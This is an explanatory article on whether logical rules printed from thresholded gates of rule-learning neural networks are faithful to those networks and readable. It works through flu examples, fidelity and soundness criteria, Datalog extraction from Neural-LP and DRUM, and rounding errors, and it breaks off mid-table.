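# Logical rules obtained by thresholding the gates of a neural network: are they faithful and readable?

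## From gates to a printed rule

Rule-learning neural networks produce a logical formula as well as predictions. Each weight acts as a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a condition, or a group of conditions, counts towards the answer. After training, a short program keeps every gate above a cut-off, drops the others and prints what remains as a rule made of AND, OR and NOT. The method appeals to people who have to justify decisions, especially in medicine and finance, because a rule about fever and cough takes seconds to read, while nobody can follow a decision through thousands of decimal weights.

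Training produces the soft model, a network whose gates have fractional values such as 0.83 or 0.12. Setting the gates above the cut-off to 1 and all the others to 0 gives the thresholded rule, which is a logical formula. The model and the rule are different functions of the same inputs, so using the rule to understand the model requires justification.

### Literals, clauses and disjunctive normal form

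A literal is a yes-or-no condition or its negation, such as "fever" or "not fever". A clause, in this field, is several literals joined by AND. (Other branches of logic use the same word for literals joined by OR.) A rule in disjunctive normal form, or DNF, consists of clauses joined by OR, and it is true when at least one clause is true. Phua (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, illustrates the form with a diagnostic rule: fever and cough, or chills and body aches, imply flu. A smaller, invented rule needs only three literals:

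(fever AND cough) OR (fever AND NOT vaccinated) → flu

The rule is true for a feverish patient who coughs and for a feverish patient who missed the vaccine, and false for everyone else. Either clause is enough to make the rule true, so it can be split into two if-then statements with the same conclusion, which is how *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) interprets a DNF. To see why the rule flagged a patient, a reader only has to find a clause that is true for that patient.

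Every yes-or-no function of yes-or-no inputs has a DNF, though sometimes a very long one. Payani and Fekri (2019), in *Learning Algorithms via Neural Logic Networks*, give an example in which conditions come in pairs and at least one of each pair must hold. For ten pairs, the rule can be stated in a short English sentence, but its DNF needs 1,024 clauses, one for each way of picking one condition from every pair.

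### Why training needs gates

Learning a DNF means choosing which literals go into each clause and which clauses go into the rule. Each choice can be written as a flag, 1 for keep and 0 for drop, so every added choice doubles the number of possible settings. Payani and Fekri (2019), in *Inductive Logic Programming via Differentiable Deep Neural Logic Networks*, give the example of learning "less than" from examples, where one clause has 18 candidate conditions and therefore 262,144 possible subsets. Older systems reduced the number of candidates by restricting the form in advance. For instance, a template that allows exactly two conditions leaves 153.

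Neural networks avoid this kind of enumeration because they learn by gradient descent. For each weight, the training program computes how a tiny change would affect the error, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error. This doesn't work for a flag, which can only be on or off. Suppose the first clause of the flu rule has lost its "cough" literal, so the rule wrongly predicts flu for every patient with a fever. Switching the literal back on would fix the mistake, but the program can't take a small step in that direction.

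Computing the flag from a continuous number does not by itself make gradient training possible. If the flag is 1 whenever the number exceeds a limit, a small change in the number almost always leaves the flag unchanged. The derivative is zero on both sides of the limit and undefined at it. *Interpretable Representation Learning for Additive Rule Ensembles* (2025) gives this as the reason for training with a smooth S-shaped curve and restoring the step only afterwards.

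An earlier method of learning logic programs gave every candidate clause an on-off flag, and a solver looked for a setting of the flags that fitted all the examples. In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, Evans and Grefenstette (2017) replaced the flags with continuous weights, which gradient descent could adjust. Payani and Fekri gave each literal within a clause its own gate. The program adjusts an unrestricted number for each gate, and a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, maps that number into the range from 0 to 1.

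### AND and OR between true and false

When gates and truth values can be fractions, AND and OR must be defined for fractions. A t-norm is a formula that extends AND from true and false to the values in between. The order and grouping of its inputs must not affect the result, raising an input must never lower the result, and combining any value with "true" must return that value. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) lists six common t-norms, of which three matter most for rule learning. In each case NOT a is 1 − a, and OR follows from AND by De Morgan's law, under which "a or b" means "not (not-a and not-b)".

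| Version | a AND b | a OR b | 0.9 AND 0.6 | 0.9 OR 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | a × b | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | 0.5 | 1 |

With inputs of 0 and 1, all three versions give the ordinary truth table. For values in between, they differ in the size of the result and in which laws of ordinary logic they preserve. In ordinary logic, "fever AND fever" is the same as "fever". The Gödel version preserves this, since the smaller of 0.7 and 0.7 is 0.7. The product version gives 0.49, so a clause that uses the same fact twice is weaker than one that uses it once.

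The versions also differ in how well they train. Evans and Grefenstette chose the product because it passes gradient information back to both inputs. The Gödel minimum passes it only to the smaller input, and the Łukasiewicz formula passes nothing back when the two values add up to less than 1. They tried all three on 20 small logic problems, and the product consistently did best. The Łukasiewicz condition becomes harder to meet as clauses grow, because n literals must sum to more than n − 1 under the general formula in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026). Three literals at 0.6 each sum to 1.8, which is below the threshold of 2, so the clause has the value 0 and receives no gradient. In a different setting, where known formulas guide the training of a network, van Krieken and colleagues got their best results from combinations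 of operators that no longer satisfy the usual laws of logic.

### The gated formula

A gate has to let a literal count fully when it stands at 1 and not at all when it stands at 0. Payani and Fekri obtained this from the expression NOT (gate AND NOT literal). Under it, a literal can spoil a clause only if its gate is on and the literal is false. In product form the expression becomes 1 − z(1 − l), where z is the gate and l the truth value of the literal. At z = 0 this equals 1 whatever the patient's condition, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. At z = 1 it equals l. Doing this for every literal and multiplying gives the value of a clause, and a product-form OR over the clauses gives the output:

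C_k = Π_j (1 − z_kj(1 − l_j))

ŷ = 1 − Π_k (1 − w_k C_k)

Here z_kj is the literal gate for literal j in clause k, C_k is the value of clause k, w_k is the clause gate that sets how much clause k counts, and ŷ is the output. The notation comes from Phua's model, the Neural Rule Inducer. *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) takes the construction from Payani and Fekri, and *Neurosymbolic Framework for Concept-Driven Logical Reasoning in Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition* (2026) also uses it. To allow negation, the designer enters each condition twice, once unchanged and once subtracted from 1, which doubles the number of literal gates.

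Suppose training on flu patients produces the gates below and drives the gates for the opposite literals (not fever, not cough, vaccinated) to 0.

| | Fever | Cough | Not vaccinated | Clause gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Clause 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

An unvaccinated patient arrives with a fever and no cough. Fever and "not vaccinated" are true, so their factors equal 1 in both clauses. The missing cough lowers clause 1 to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and clause 2 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Multiplying these by their clause gates gives 0.18 and 0.56. The output is 1 − (0.82 × 0.44), or about 0.64, so a classifier that treats anything above 0.5 as a yes predicts flu.

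The same formula shows where a gate gets its training signal. The derivative of a clause with respect to one of its literal gates is (l_j − 1) times the product of the other factors. This is zero when the literal is true, so a literal gate learns only from patients in whom the literal is false. For example, in a vaccinated patient with a fever, no cough and no flu, the derivative for the cough gate in clause 1 is −0.9. Raising that gate therefore lowers the clause value, as it should for a patient without flu. If a hospital's records contained only patients with fevers, the fever gates would get no signal. Unless an added penalty moved them, they would stay at their initial values, and whether "fever" appeared in the printed rule would be an accident.

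Long clauses bring a second difficulty because the product of many fractions is tiny, and the gradient shrinks with it. A hundred factors of 0.9, for example, multiply to less than 0.00003. Payani and Fekri handled large inputs by starting most gates close to 0, where the factors are close to 1. Wang and colleagues found that this doesn't work with hundreds of features, so they passed the product v through 1/(1 − log v), which still maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 but approaches zero far more slowly.

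### Thresholding

Printing the rule takes one comparison per gate. With a cut-off of 0.5, clause 1 keeps "fever" and "cough" and loses "not vaccinated". Clause 2 keeps "fever" and "not vaccinated" and loses "cough". Both clause gates pass, and the result is the rule given earlier:

(fever AND cough) OR (fever AND NOT vaccinated) → flu

Three yes-or-no facts allow eight kinds of patient, few enough to compare the soft model and the rule on all of them.

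| Fever | Cough | Vaccinated | Soft output | Printed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 0.97 | flu |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.86 | flu |
| yes | no | no | 0.64 | flu |
| yes | no | yes | 0.35 | no flu |
| no | yes | no | 0.28 | no flu |
| no | no | no | 0.18 | no flu |
| no | yes | yes | 0.16 | no flu |
| no | no | yes | 0.08 | no flu |

The rule and the soft model agree everywhere in this case, although the rule no longer separates the patient at 0.97 from the one at 0.64. The agreement depends on these gate values. Gates at 0.51 and 0.99 print the same way, so many soft models share this rule.

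Researchers usually tidy the rule as well as thresholding the gates. Gradient descent can leave a gate at 1 for an unnecessary literal, because lowering the gate would not reduce the error. Payani and Fekri therefore switch off each kept literal in turn after training and delete it if the error stays the same. Phua removes one literal from any contradictory pair, because a clause containing both "fever" and "not fever" can never be true, and lists the learned rules without duplicate clauses. If every literal gate in a clause falls below the cut-off but the clause gate does not, the formula for C_k gives 1 for everyone, so the rule predicts flu for the whole population. If no clause is kept, the rule is empty and never true. Phua's model produced an empty rule for one of the five classes in a data set of nursery-school applications.

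A cut-off of 0.5 is common but not universal. Evans and Grefenstette printed every clause with a weight above 0.1, a cut-off they called arbitrary. Their weights form a probability distribution over candidate clauses.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks long before they trained gates. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, count 81 methods. They date the first to 1988 and describe a busy decade after it, then a decline and a recent revival. In an early medical application, *A Neural Expert System with Automated Extraction of Fuzzy If-Then Rules*, Hayashi (1990) extracted diagnostic rules from a trained network. Many early methods searched a trained network for combinations of inputs that would switch a given unit on, and a unit with n yes-or-no inputs has up to 2^n such combinations.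 Other researchers built networks around rules they already had. *Neural-Symbolic Computing*, a survey by d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019), highlights two such systems, KBANN and CILP, which encoded existing knowledge in a network, trained it further on data and extracted rules again. With gated networks, researchers need neither the search nor the prior rules, because the weights contain a candidate rule from the first step of training.

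Bizzaro and Daniele (2025), in *Logic of Hypotheses*, describe these "neural networks with soft gates" as a separate family, used mostly on tables of yes-or-no data. Accuracy has been a weak point of these networks. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, fixed a set of random rules and trained only the weights that combine them into a decision. This model was more accurate than every published gradient-trained rule learner in their comparison. A model can therefore predict well from randomly chosen conditions, so good predictions are weak evidence that training has picked the right ones.

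### The argument for reading the rule

People who print rules want more from them than accuracy. Phua writes of "insights that we can actually trust and use", and Wang and colleagues expect practitioners to understand how a model decides by analysing its rules. Neither paper sets out the reasoning in full, but it needs four premises:

1. The printed rule agrees with the model that decides.
2. The clauses kept are the ones that matter.
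3. A person can follow the rule.
4. The symbols in the rule stand for what their labels name.

Therefore, the reader knows why the model decided as it did.

The flu rule shows what each premise contributes. If a clinic runs the soft model while its doctors read the printed rule, any patient on whom the two differ gets an explanation for a decision the software did not make. Even a rule that matches the model on every patient can contain a clause that covers almost nobody or is made redundant by another. Two clauses of two literals are easy to follow, but Evans and Grefenstette concede that learned programs become less readable as they grow and contain more terms the system invented.

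The fourth premise concerns what the rule's terms refer to outside the formula. "Fever" might come from a thermometer, a patient's recollection or another network's reading of a thermal image. In Phua's diabetes experiment, the model printed a rule that combined high glucose with older age, where "high" meant above the data set's median. A doctor who took "high" to mean above a clinical limit would follow the logic correctly but be wrong about which patients the rule covers.

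## What it means for a rule to be faithful to a network

The case for reading a rule depends first on whether it agrees with the network, but there are several kinds of agreement, and a rule can have one without another. Wurm (2025) points out in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that researchers often use "fidelity" and "completeness" for agreement with the training data, although the words suggest agreement with the network.

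### Five properties of a rule

Accuracy is the share of inputs in a sample on which the rule gives the correct label. Fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the rule and the model give the same answer, correct or not. Agreement on every possible input is much stricter than fidelity, because it also covers inputs outside the sample.

A rule is sound for a model if it never predicts flu where the model doesn't, and complete if it predicts flu wherever the model does. A faithful rule is both, so it agrees fully with the model. Exact recovery means that the learned rule is logically equivalent to the rule that generated the data, regardless of what the model predicts. Researchers can check this only when they know the generating rule, usually because they made the data themselves.

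The flu network can show how these properties come apart. Suppose training had left the clause gate of clause 2 at 0.4 instead of 0.7. An unvaccinated patient with a fever and no cough would then get an output of 0.44 instead of 0.64, and the model would predict no flu. It would predict flu for feverish patients who cough and for nobody else. Suppose also that the original two-clause rule is the truth about flu, and that a clinic has records of 100 patients:

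| Patients | Number | Truth | Soft model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, cough, not vaccinated | 20 | flu | flu |
| Fever, cough, vaccinated | 20 | flu | flu |
| Fever, no cough, not vaccinated | 10 | flu | no flu |
| Fever, no cough, vaccinated | 10 | no flu | no flu |
| No fever | 40 | no flu | no flu |

Four candidate rules then score as follows.

| Rule for flu | Accuracy | Fidelity | Sound | Complete | Exact recovery |
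|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fever AND cough | 90% | 100% | yes | yes | no |
| (fever AND cough) OR (fever AND NOT vaccinated) | 100% | 90% | no | yes | yes |
| fever AND cough AND NOT vaccinated | 70% | 80% | yes | no | no |
| fever | 90% | 80% | no | yes | no |

A cut-off of 0.5 drops clause 2 and leaves the rule "fever AND cough", which describes the model perfectly but is wrong about ten patients. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 on the same gates keeps clause 2. The resulting two-clause rule is right about every patient, but it misdescribes the model.

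Now suppose the ten unvaccinated patients with a fever and no cough had never come to the clinic. On the other 90, both rules have 100% accuracy and 100% fidelity, so no statistic from those records can tell them apart. The two-clause rule still wouldn't be faithful, and "fever AND cough" still wouldn't be the rule that generated the data. A bigger sample helps only with patients like those in it. If a rule and a model agree on 1,000 patients drawn at random from a population, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of that population. The figure doesn't apply to another hospital with different patients.

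### The classic criteria

In a 1995 survey, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed four criteria for extracted rules: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues still give the same list. Zhou (2004) gives the usual definitions in *Rule Extraction*. Accuracy is the percentage of test examples that the rules classify correctly, and fidelity is the percentage on which they agree with the network. Rules are consistent if those extracted after different training runs classify the test examples in the same way. Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. All four can be measured, but none requires the rules to agree with the network outside the test set.

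Zhou's main point is that accuracy and fidelity can conflict. When the network gets a test example wrong, a rule can give the right answer only by disagreeing with the network, which lowers its fidelity. A rule with 100% fidelity has exactly the network's accuracy. Several research groups had found that their extracted rules were more accurate than the network, and making those rules completely faithful would remove that advantage.

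For Zhou, whether a rule should be faithful or accurate depends on what it is for. Someone who trains a network only to find an accurate, readable classifier should ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to know how a trained network works should ignore accuracy. A rule that is more accurate than the network doesn't serve the second purpose, because it can't be a correct account of what the network does.

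*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measures how far fidelity and accuracy can diverge, using linear formulas instead of logical rules. In one experiment, a linear formula was fitted to a network's predictions of medical insurance costs. The formula had high fidelity, explaining 92% of the variance in those predictions. It explained only 67% of the variance in the actual costs, less than the network (87%) and less than a linear formula fitted directly to the costs (78%). The network's behavior was mostly close to linear, but its advantage over a linear model came from the nonlinear part.

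In a second experiment, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the network only on the middle 80% of incomes. The linear formula made larger errors than the network in that range and smaller ones in the top 10%. Fidelity did not reflect this difference, since it was about 0.65 in both ranges.

### Faithful to which model?

Whether a rule needs to be faithful depends on which model the clinic uses. If the clinic discards the soft model and uses the thresholded rule, the rule is faithful by definition because it is now the model in use. The remaining question is how much performance changes when the rule replaces the soft model, which is called the discretization gap. In the example above, switching to "fever AND cough" does not reduce performance, and switching to the two-clause rule improves it by ten percentage points.

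A clinic might keep the soft model instead, perhaps because it wants graded scores or because thresholding loses too much accuracy. Somebody then has to show that the printed rule agrees with that model. A high fidelity score is evidence that they agree on typical patients, but the doctor wants an explanation for one particular patient, who may not be typical.

A paper may report the soft model's accuracy and then print the thresholded rule as evidence that the method is interpretable, but the soft model and the rule are different functions. Readers who plan to deploy the rule need to know the rule's own accuracy, while those who plan to deploy the soft model need evidence that the rule is faithful to it.

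The flu rule needed only eight comparisons, but with 30 yes-or-no conditions, comparing the rule with the network on every input takes more than a billion. Wurm proved that checking whether an extracted rule holds on every input is co-NP-complete, both for networks of on-off units and for networks of ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. A single counterexample refutes a rule, but no algorithm can rule out all counterexamples quickly for every network unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. This is a worst-case result, so particular networks may be easy to check.

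Researchers can prove a theorem about a whole family of networks and the procedure that extracts rules from them, so they don't have to check each network separately. A group at the University of Oxford did this for two well-known rule learners, Neural-LP and DRUM.

### Networks that count paths

Neural-LP and DRUM work on knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts such as contact(alice, bob) and diagnose(bob, flu). They use the known facts to predict missing ones. Their printed rules are in Datalog, a language of if-then rules with variables:

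diagnose(x, y) ← contact(x, z) AND diagnose(z, y)

In words, x has disease y if x has been in contact with someone, z, who has y. The conditions describe a path through the graph, such as a contact link from Alice to Bob followed by a diagnosis link from Bob to flu. Because the rule contains variables, it applies to any graph with these relations. Soundness and completeness therefore cover every possible collection of facts, including facts about people and contacts absent from the training data.

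The networks find paths by multiplying matrices. The contact matrix has a 1 in Alice's row and Bob's column if the two have been in contact, and a 0 otherwise. The diagnosis matrix does the same for people and diseases. Multiplying the two gives, in the entry for Alice and flu, the number of Alice's contacts who have flu. During training, the network learns how much weight to give each relation at each step of a path. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, proved that DRUM's output then equals

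score(x, y) = Σ_r φ(r) · q_r(x, y)

Here r ranges over all chains of relations up to a fixed length, φ(r) is the chain's nonnegative weight, and q_r(x, y) is the number of different paths from x to y along the chain. The model predicts the fact if the score is strictly greater than a prediction threshold. The earlier paper *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) contains a similar formula for Neural-LP.

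Wang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a flu example. Suppose the chain "contact, then diagnosis" has weight 1, every other chain has weight 0, and the prediction threshold is 1.5. If Alice has had contact with one flu patient, her score is 1, so the model makes no diagnosis. With two, her score is 2, so the model diagnoses flu.

A plain Datalog rule can't express this, because it applies as soon as its conditions match once. Writing the conditions twice, with z₁ for one contact and z₂ for the other, doesn't help, because z₁ and z₂ can both be Bob.

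### Two theorems about extraction

The standard extraction procedure computes a confidence score for each chain from the learned weights and prints the chains whose scores exceed a cut-off. For both systems, the Oxford group proved that the printed rules are sound if this cut-off is at least as high as the prediction threshold. This holds because a printed rule applies only if the graph contains at least one matching path, and that path alone contributes at least the rule's confidence score. Every other contribution is zero or positive, so the total exceeds the threshold and the model predicts the same fact as the rule. A lower cut-off does not guarantee soundness.

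In the flu example, the chain has a confidence score of 1. A cut-off of 1.5 yields no rules, which is sound but leaves every diagnosis unexplained. A cut-off of 0.9 yields the contact rule, which diagnoses Alice after a single contact and is therefore unsound. The proof also assumes that a dropped chain could only have raised the score. In the gated formula for flu, a dropped literal can lower a clause's value, so the guarantee does not apply.

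The other theorem is that some Neural-LP and DRUM models have no faithful Datalog program. In the flu example, the proof compares two graphs. In the smaller one, Alice has been in contact with Bob, who has flu, and the model makes no diagnosis. The larger graph adds Carol, who also has flu and has also been in contact with Alice, and there the model diagnoses Alice. Suppose some Datalog program matched the model on both graphs. A program can name only finitely many people, so we can choose Carol to be someone it doesn't name. Replacing Carol with Bob throughout the larger graph turns it into the smaller one. The program must still diagnose Alice after this replacement, because plain Datalog rules can't require two people to be different. But the model makes no diagnosis on the smaller graph, so the program doesn't match it.

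Besides predictions that depend on counting, the printed rules can miss predictions that depend on the sum of different chains. Suppose Alice has a fever, which indicates flu, and has been in contact with one flu patient. If each chain contributes 0.8, the total of 1.6 passes a threshold of 1.5, although neither chain passes alone. Datalog can express this case by joining both chains in one rule, but the standard procedure prints only single chains.

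In practice, the rules explained only a small part of what the models predicted. Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural-LP on 12 benchmark graphs and set the cut-off equal to the prediction threshold, which gives the largest set of rules that the theorem guarantees to be sound. On the benchmarks from two general collections of facts, FB15K-237 and NELL-995, the rules often derived less than 3% of the facts the model predicted. On those from WN18RR, a graph of relations between words, they typically derived between 5% and 30%. This is partly because, with chains of up to three steps, a rule's score was a product of seven learned numbers. Most of these were below 0.5, and 0.5 to the seventh power is about 0.008, so few rules survived a cut-off of 0.01. For DRUM, the corresponding rules derived less than 7% of the predicted facts at every threshold tested.

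### Repairing the rules, or the model

Wang and colleagues offer two remedies: extending the rule language until it matches the model, or restricting the model until plain Datalog is enough.

The extended language adds inequalities, so that a rule can require different people:

diagnose(x, y) ← contact(x, z₁) AND diagnose(z₁, y) AND contact(x, z₂) AND diagnose(z₂, y) AND z₁ ≠ z₂

This rule matches the flu model exactly, provided that different names always refer to different people. The number of copies is limited because, with enough paths, the score passes the threshold whatever else is in the graph. For a chain of two or more steps with weight φ and a prediction threshold β, the limit is β/φ rounded down, plus one. With φ = 1 and β = 1.5, it is 2. With φ = 0.1 and β = 0.75, it is 8, and the rule needs eight contacts, eight diagnoses and 28 inequalities to ensure that the contacts are all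 different. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rules with so many conditions may be hard to interpret.

The algorithm provably extracts a faithful set of counting rules from any DRUM model, but it is far too slow for general use because it checks every combination of path counts over all chains. The smallest WN18RR graphs have nine relations. Each can run in either direction, which gives 18 possible steps and 342 chains of one or two steps. Even if the algorithm only had to check whether each chain was present or absent, there would be 2^342 combinations, a number with 103 digits.

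A faster algorithm, which finished in under three minutes on every benchmark, extracts counting rules for one particular graph. On that graph, the rules derive exactly the model's predictions. On a new graph, they can miss some predictions but can't add any that the model doesn't make. That may be enough for a hospital whose data rarely change.

The alternative is to change the model so that it doesn't count matching paths. In *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, Tena Cucala and colleagues replaced the sums in Neural-LP with maximums, so that ten matching paths give the same score as the best one. The standard procedure then yields a faithful Datalog program when the cut-off equals the prediction threshold. They judged the restricted model's performance comparable to the original's, although the results were mixed. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was higher for the restricted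 model on 11 of the 12 benchmarks. In several cases the gain was less than one point, but on one NELL-995 benchmark F1 rose from 12.3 to 60.7. Accuracy fell on three benchmarks, with the largest drop, from 46.0% to 17.0%, on one from WN18RR.

Similar changes to DRUM lowered F1 on most benchmarks. A DRUM model sums the outputs of several submodels, so Wang and colleagues could replace sums with maximums in two places. SMDRUM takes the maximum within each submodel and still sums the results. It can't count paths, but it can join chains, as in the fever plus contact example. MMDRUM takes the maximum throughout, and each of its rules is a single chain. It can't express a rule such as "a person born in a country and living there is a citizen of it", which needs two separate links between the same person and country.

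| Model | Faithful rules | Time to extract them | F1, NELL-995 v1 | F1, WN18RR v2 | F1, Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRUM | counting rules | impractical | 85.4 | 75.6 | 89.4 |
| SMDRUM | joined chains | unfinished after 3 hours | 81.4 | 68.5 | 90.1 |
| MMDRUM | single chains | under 10 seconds | 31.9 | 61.8 | 93.1 |

The table shows only some of the benchmarks. On the graphs from FB15K-237 and most of those from NELL-995, the three models performed about equally well. The full DRUM model did clearly better than the others on all four WN18RR graphs. On Family, a graph of kinship relations, the most restricted model did best. Whether faithfulness reduces accuracy therefore depends on whether counting and joining help with the task, and designers can find out only by training both versions.

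*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) studies graph neural networks, which pass numbers between linked items in a graph. It reports that networks trained without restrictions had no sound Datalog rules, even on data generated by simple rules. Clamping the weights increased the number of sound rules but lowered accuracy.

Where sound rules exist, they can reveal faults in the network. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that average over neighbours. On one benchmark, it reports an average of 29 sound rules with no conditions, meaning that the network predicted the conclusion whatever the facts were. The paper calls these rules "clearly absurd" and says the network learned them. Soundness justifies attributing the rules to the network, because without that guarantee the extraction method might have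 introduced the absurdity.

### Exact rules for ordinary tables

Most gated networks take a fixed list of features for each patient rather than a graph. A faithful rule then always exists, because every yes-or-no function of such features has a DNF. The obstacle is the rule's length. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) shows this with an algorithm that converts an ordinary ReLU network into a list of rules. The algorithm requires categorical features, such as colour or size, so Lal and Mithal first sort numbers into ranges.

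The conversion works because a ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay on. NN2Rules goes through the network layer by layer, finds combinations of feature values that fix which units are on, and records the linear formula that applies to each. One of their examples is a small network that judges whether a tomato is ripe. Let r be 1 for a red tomato and 0 for a yellow one, and let b be 1 for a medium or big tomato and 0 for a small one. After simplification the two hidden units are

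n₁ = ReLU(3r + b − 3)

n₂ = ReLU(r + b − 1)

and the network answers "ripe" when n₁ + n₂ is at least 1. For a red tomato that isn't small, both units equal 1 and the answer is "ripe". For every other tomato both units are 0. The network is therefore equivalent to two rules: red and medium means ripe, and red and big means ripe.

Lal and Mithal tested the method on four standard data sets, using a network with nine hidden units. The full list of rules for a positive answer had 100% fidelity by construction. They also made a shorter list of only the rules that applied to at least one training example.

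| Data set | Rules, full list | Rules, short list | Fidelity of short list | Its fidelity on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

Rules extracted after training can describe a network exactly. NN2Rules does this, though it needed 12,802 rules for a network with nine hidden units and nine features, about seven times as many as it would take to memorise every distinct positive example in the training data. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) attributes an "irreducible fidelity gap" to early methods that trained a continuous network and approximated it with rules afterwards. Since NN2Rules also works after training and leaves no gap, the timing of the extraction can't be the cause. The gap appears when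 someone shortens or approximates the extracted rules.

Every rule in the list leads to a positive answer, so deleting rules can only change answers from yes to no. The short list is therefore sound but incomplete. On Contraception, it was slightly more accurate than the network (65.4% against 64.7%) because some of the lost positives had been mistakes. This is the conflict Zhou described, in which lower fidelity brings higher accuracy.

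On Nursery, the pruned list agreed with the network on 98.5% of the test examples but on only 53.1% of those the network got wrong. These errors made up only about 1.2% of the test data, but nearly half of them were positive answers that no remaining rule explained, and a person debugging the network would want an explanation for those cases. This is a reason for caution about Lal and Mithal's conclusion that users can safely prune the list to make it easier to understand.

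## How rounding the gates changes the answer

Deleting rules from a long list can make it disagree with the network, and in a gated network, rounding can cause disagreement before any rule is deleted. Thresholding at 0.5 never moves a gate by more than 0.5, and in a well-trained network most gates move much less. But the output depends on all the gates together, so a few moderate changes or many tiny ones can move it across the decision line. Throughout, 0.5 is the cut-off for gates, inputs and outputs, and AND and OR take their product form unless stated otherwise.

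### Values above one half can multiply to less

In an example from Bizzaro and Daniele, a network weighs two conditions, a and b, with gates of 0.6 and 0.4. Condition a has the truth value 0.7, and b is false and contributes nothing. The output is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is below the cut-off and counts as false. Rounding makes the formula true, because the gate on a and the truth value of a are each above the cut-off and both become 1. Using the Gödel minimum instead of the product would give 0.6, which is also above the cut-off.

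The 0.7 in this example is a fractional input. With yes-or-no inputs and no leftover gates, a true clause has the value 1, so a clause gate of 0.6 produces an output of at least 0.6 and the error can't occur. A leftover gate can cause the error even with yes-or-no inputs, because it can make the clause value fractional. Suppose a clause has a clause gate of 0.6, a gate of 1 on "fever" and a gate of 0.3 on "cough". The printed rule is "fever → flu". For a feverish patient without a cough, the clause value is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the output is again 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the model doesn't predict flu even though the rule does.

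Fractional inputs are also common in practice. Phua's model represents an unknown fact as 0.5. If nobody recorded a patient's fever or cough, the soft value of "fever AND cough" is 0.25 and the soft value of "fever OR cough" is 0.75. The model can still produce an output, but the printed rule has no truth value until someone supplies the facts. In a network with several layers of AND and OR, every layer after the first receives fractions, even if the patient's record contains only yes and no.

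### Dropped clauses can add up

Rounding can also turn a positive prediction into a negative one. Suppose the network has only two clauses, each with a clause gate of 0.3, and a patient satisfies both. Both gates are below the cut-off, so the printed rule is empty and never predicts flu. But the soft OR gives 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so the model predicts flu. With five such clauses, the model would predict flu fairly confidently, with an output of 0.83, but the printed rule would still be empty.

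A clause in the printed rule can also add to the model's output when it is false. A literal with a gate of 0.6 passes the cut-off, so the printed rule requires it to be true. In the soft model, the same literal only multiplies the clause's value by 0.4 when it is false. If the rule has two clauses, each with a clause gate of 1 and one such literal, a patient for whom only those two literals are false gets an output of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The model therefore predicts flu for this patient, although both printed clauses are false.

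These two rules are incomplete, whereas the rule "fever → flu" above is unsound. Both kinds of disagreement can occur in a single network, on different patients.

### Leftover literal gates can cancel a clause

Suppose the rule keeps a clause whose clause gate is 1, and twelve literals left out of the printed clause have gates of 0.06. If all twelve are false for a patient, each multiplies the clause value by 0.94, which reduces it to 0.94¹², or about 0.48. This is below the cutoff of 0.5, so the model predicts no flu even though the printed clause is true. With eleven such literals, the value would be about 0.51, still above the cutoff. Each gate is within 0.06 of its rounded value, so none looks doubtful on its own.

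This gets worse as the number of features grows. *Transparent Classification with Multilayer Logical Perceptrons and Random Binarization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) converts a set of census records with 14 features into 155 yes-or-no features, one for each category or range of values. A person falls into one category per original feature, so 14 of the 155 are true and 141 are false. Leftover gates of just 0.005 on those 141 would cut a clause's value to 0.49. A programmer who listed the gates to two decimal places would see 0.01 or 0.00 and have little reason to worry.

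### The largest weight can pick the wrong operation

Some networks select one option from several instead of keeping or dropping each one separately. In a differentiable logic gate network, each unit takes two inputs and has 16 weights that add up to 1, one for each possible yes-or-no operation on those inputs, such as AND, OR or "copy the first input". During training, the unit outputs the weighted average of the 16 results. After training, it outputs only the result of the operation with the largest weight.

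*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel et al., 2025) describes a unit with a weight of 0.4 on "A", 0.3 on "B" and 0.3 on "A OR B".

| A | B | Soft output | After rounding (A) | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
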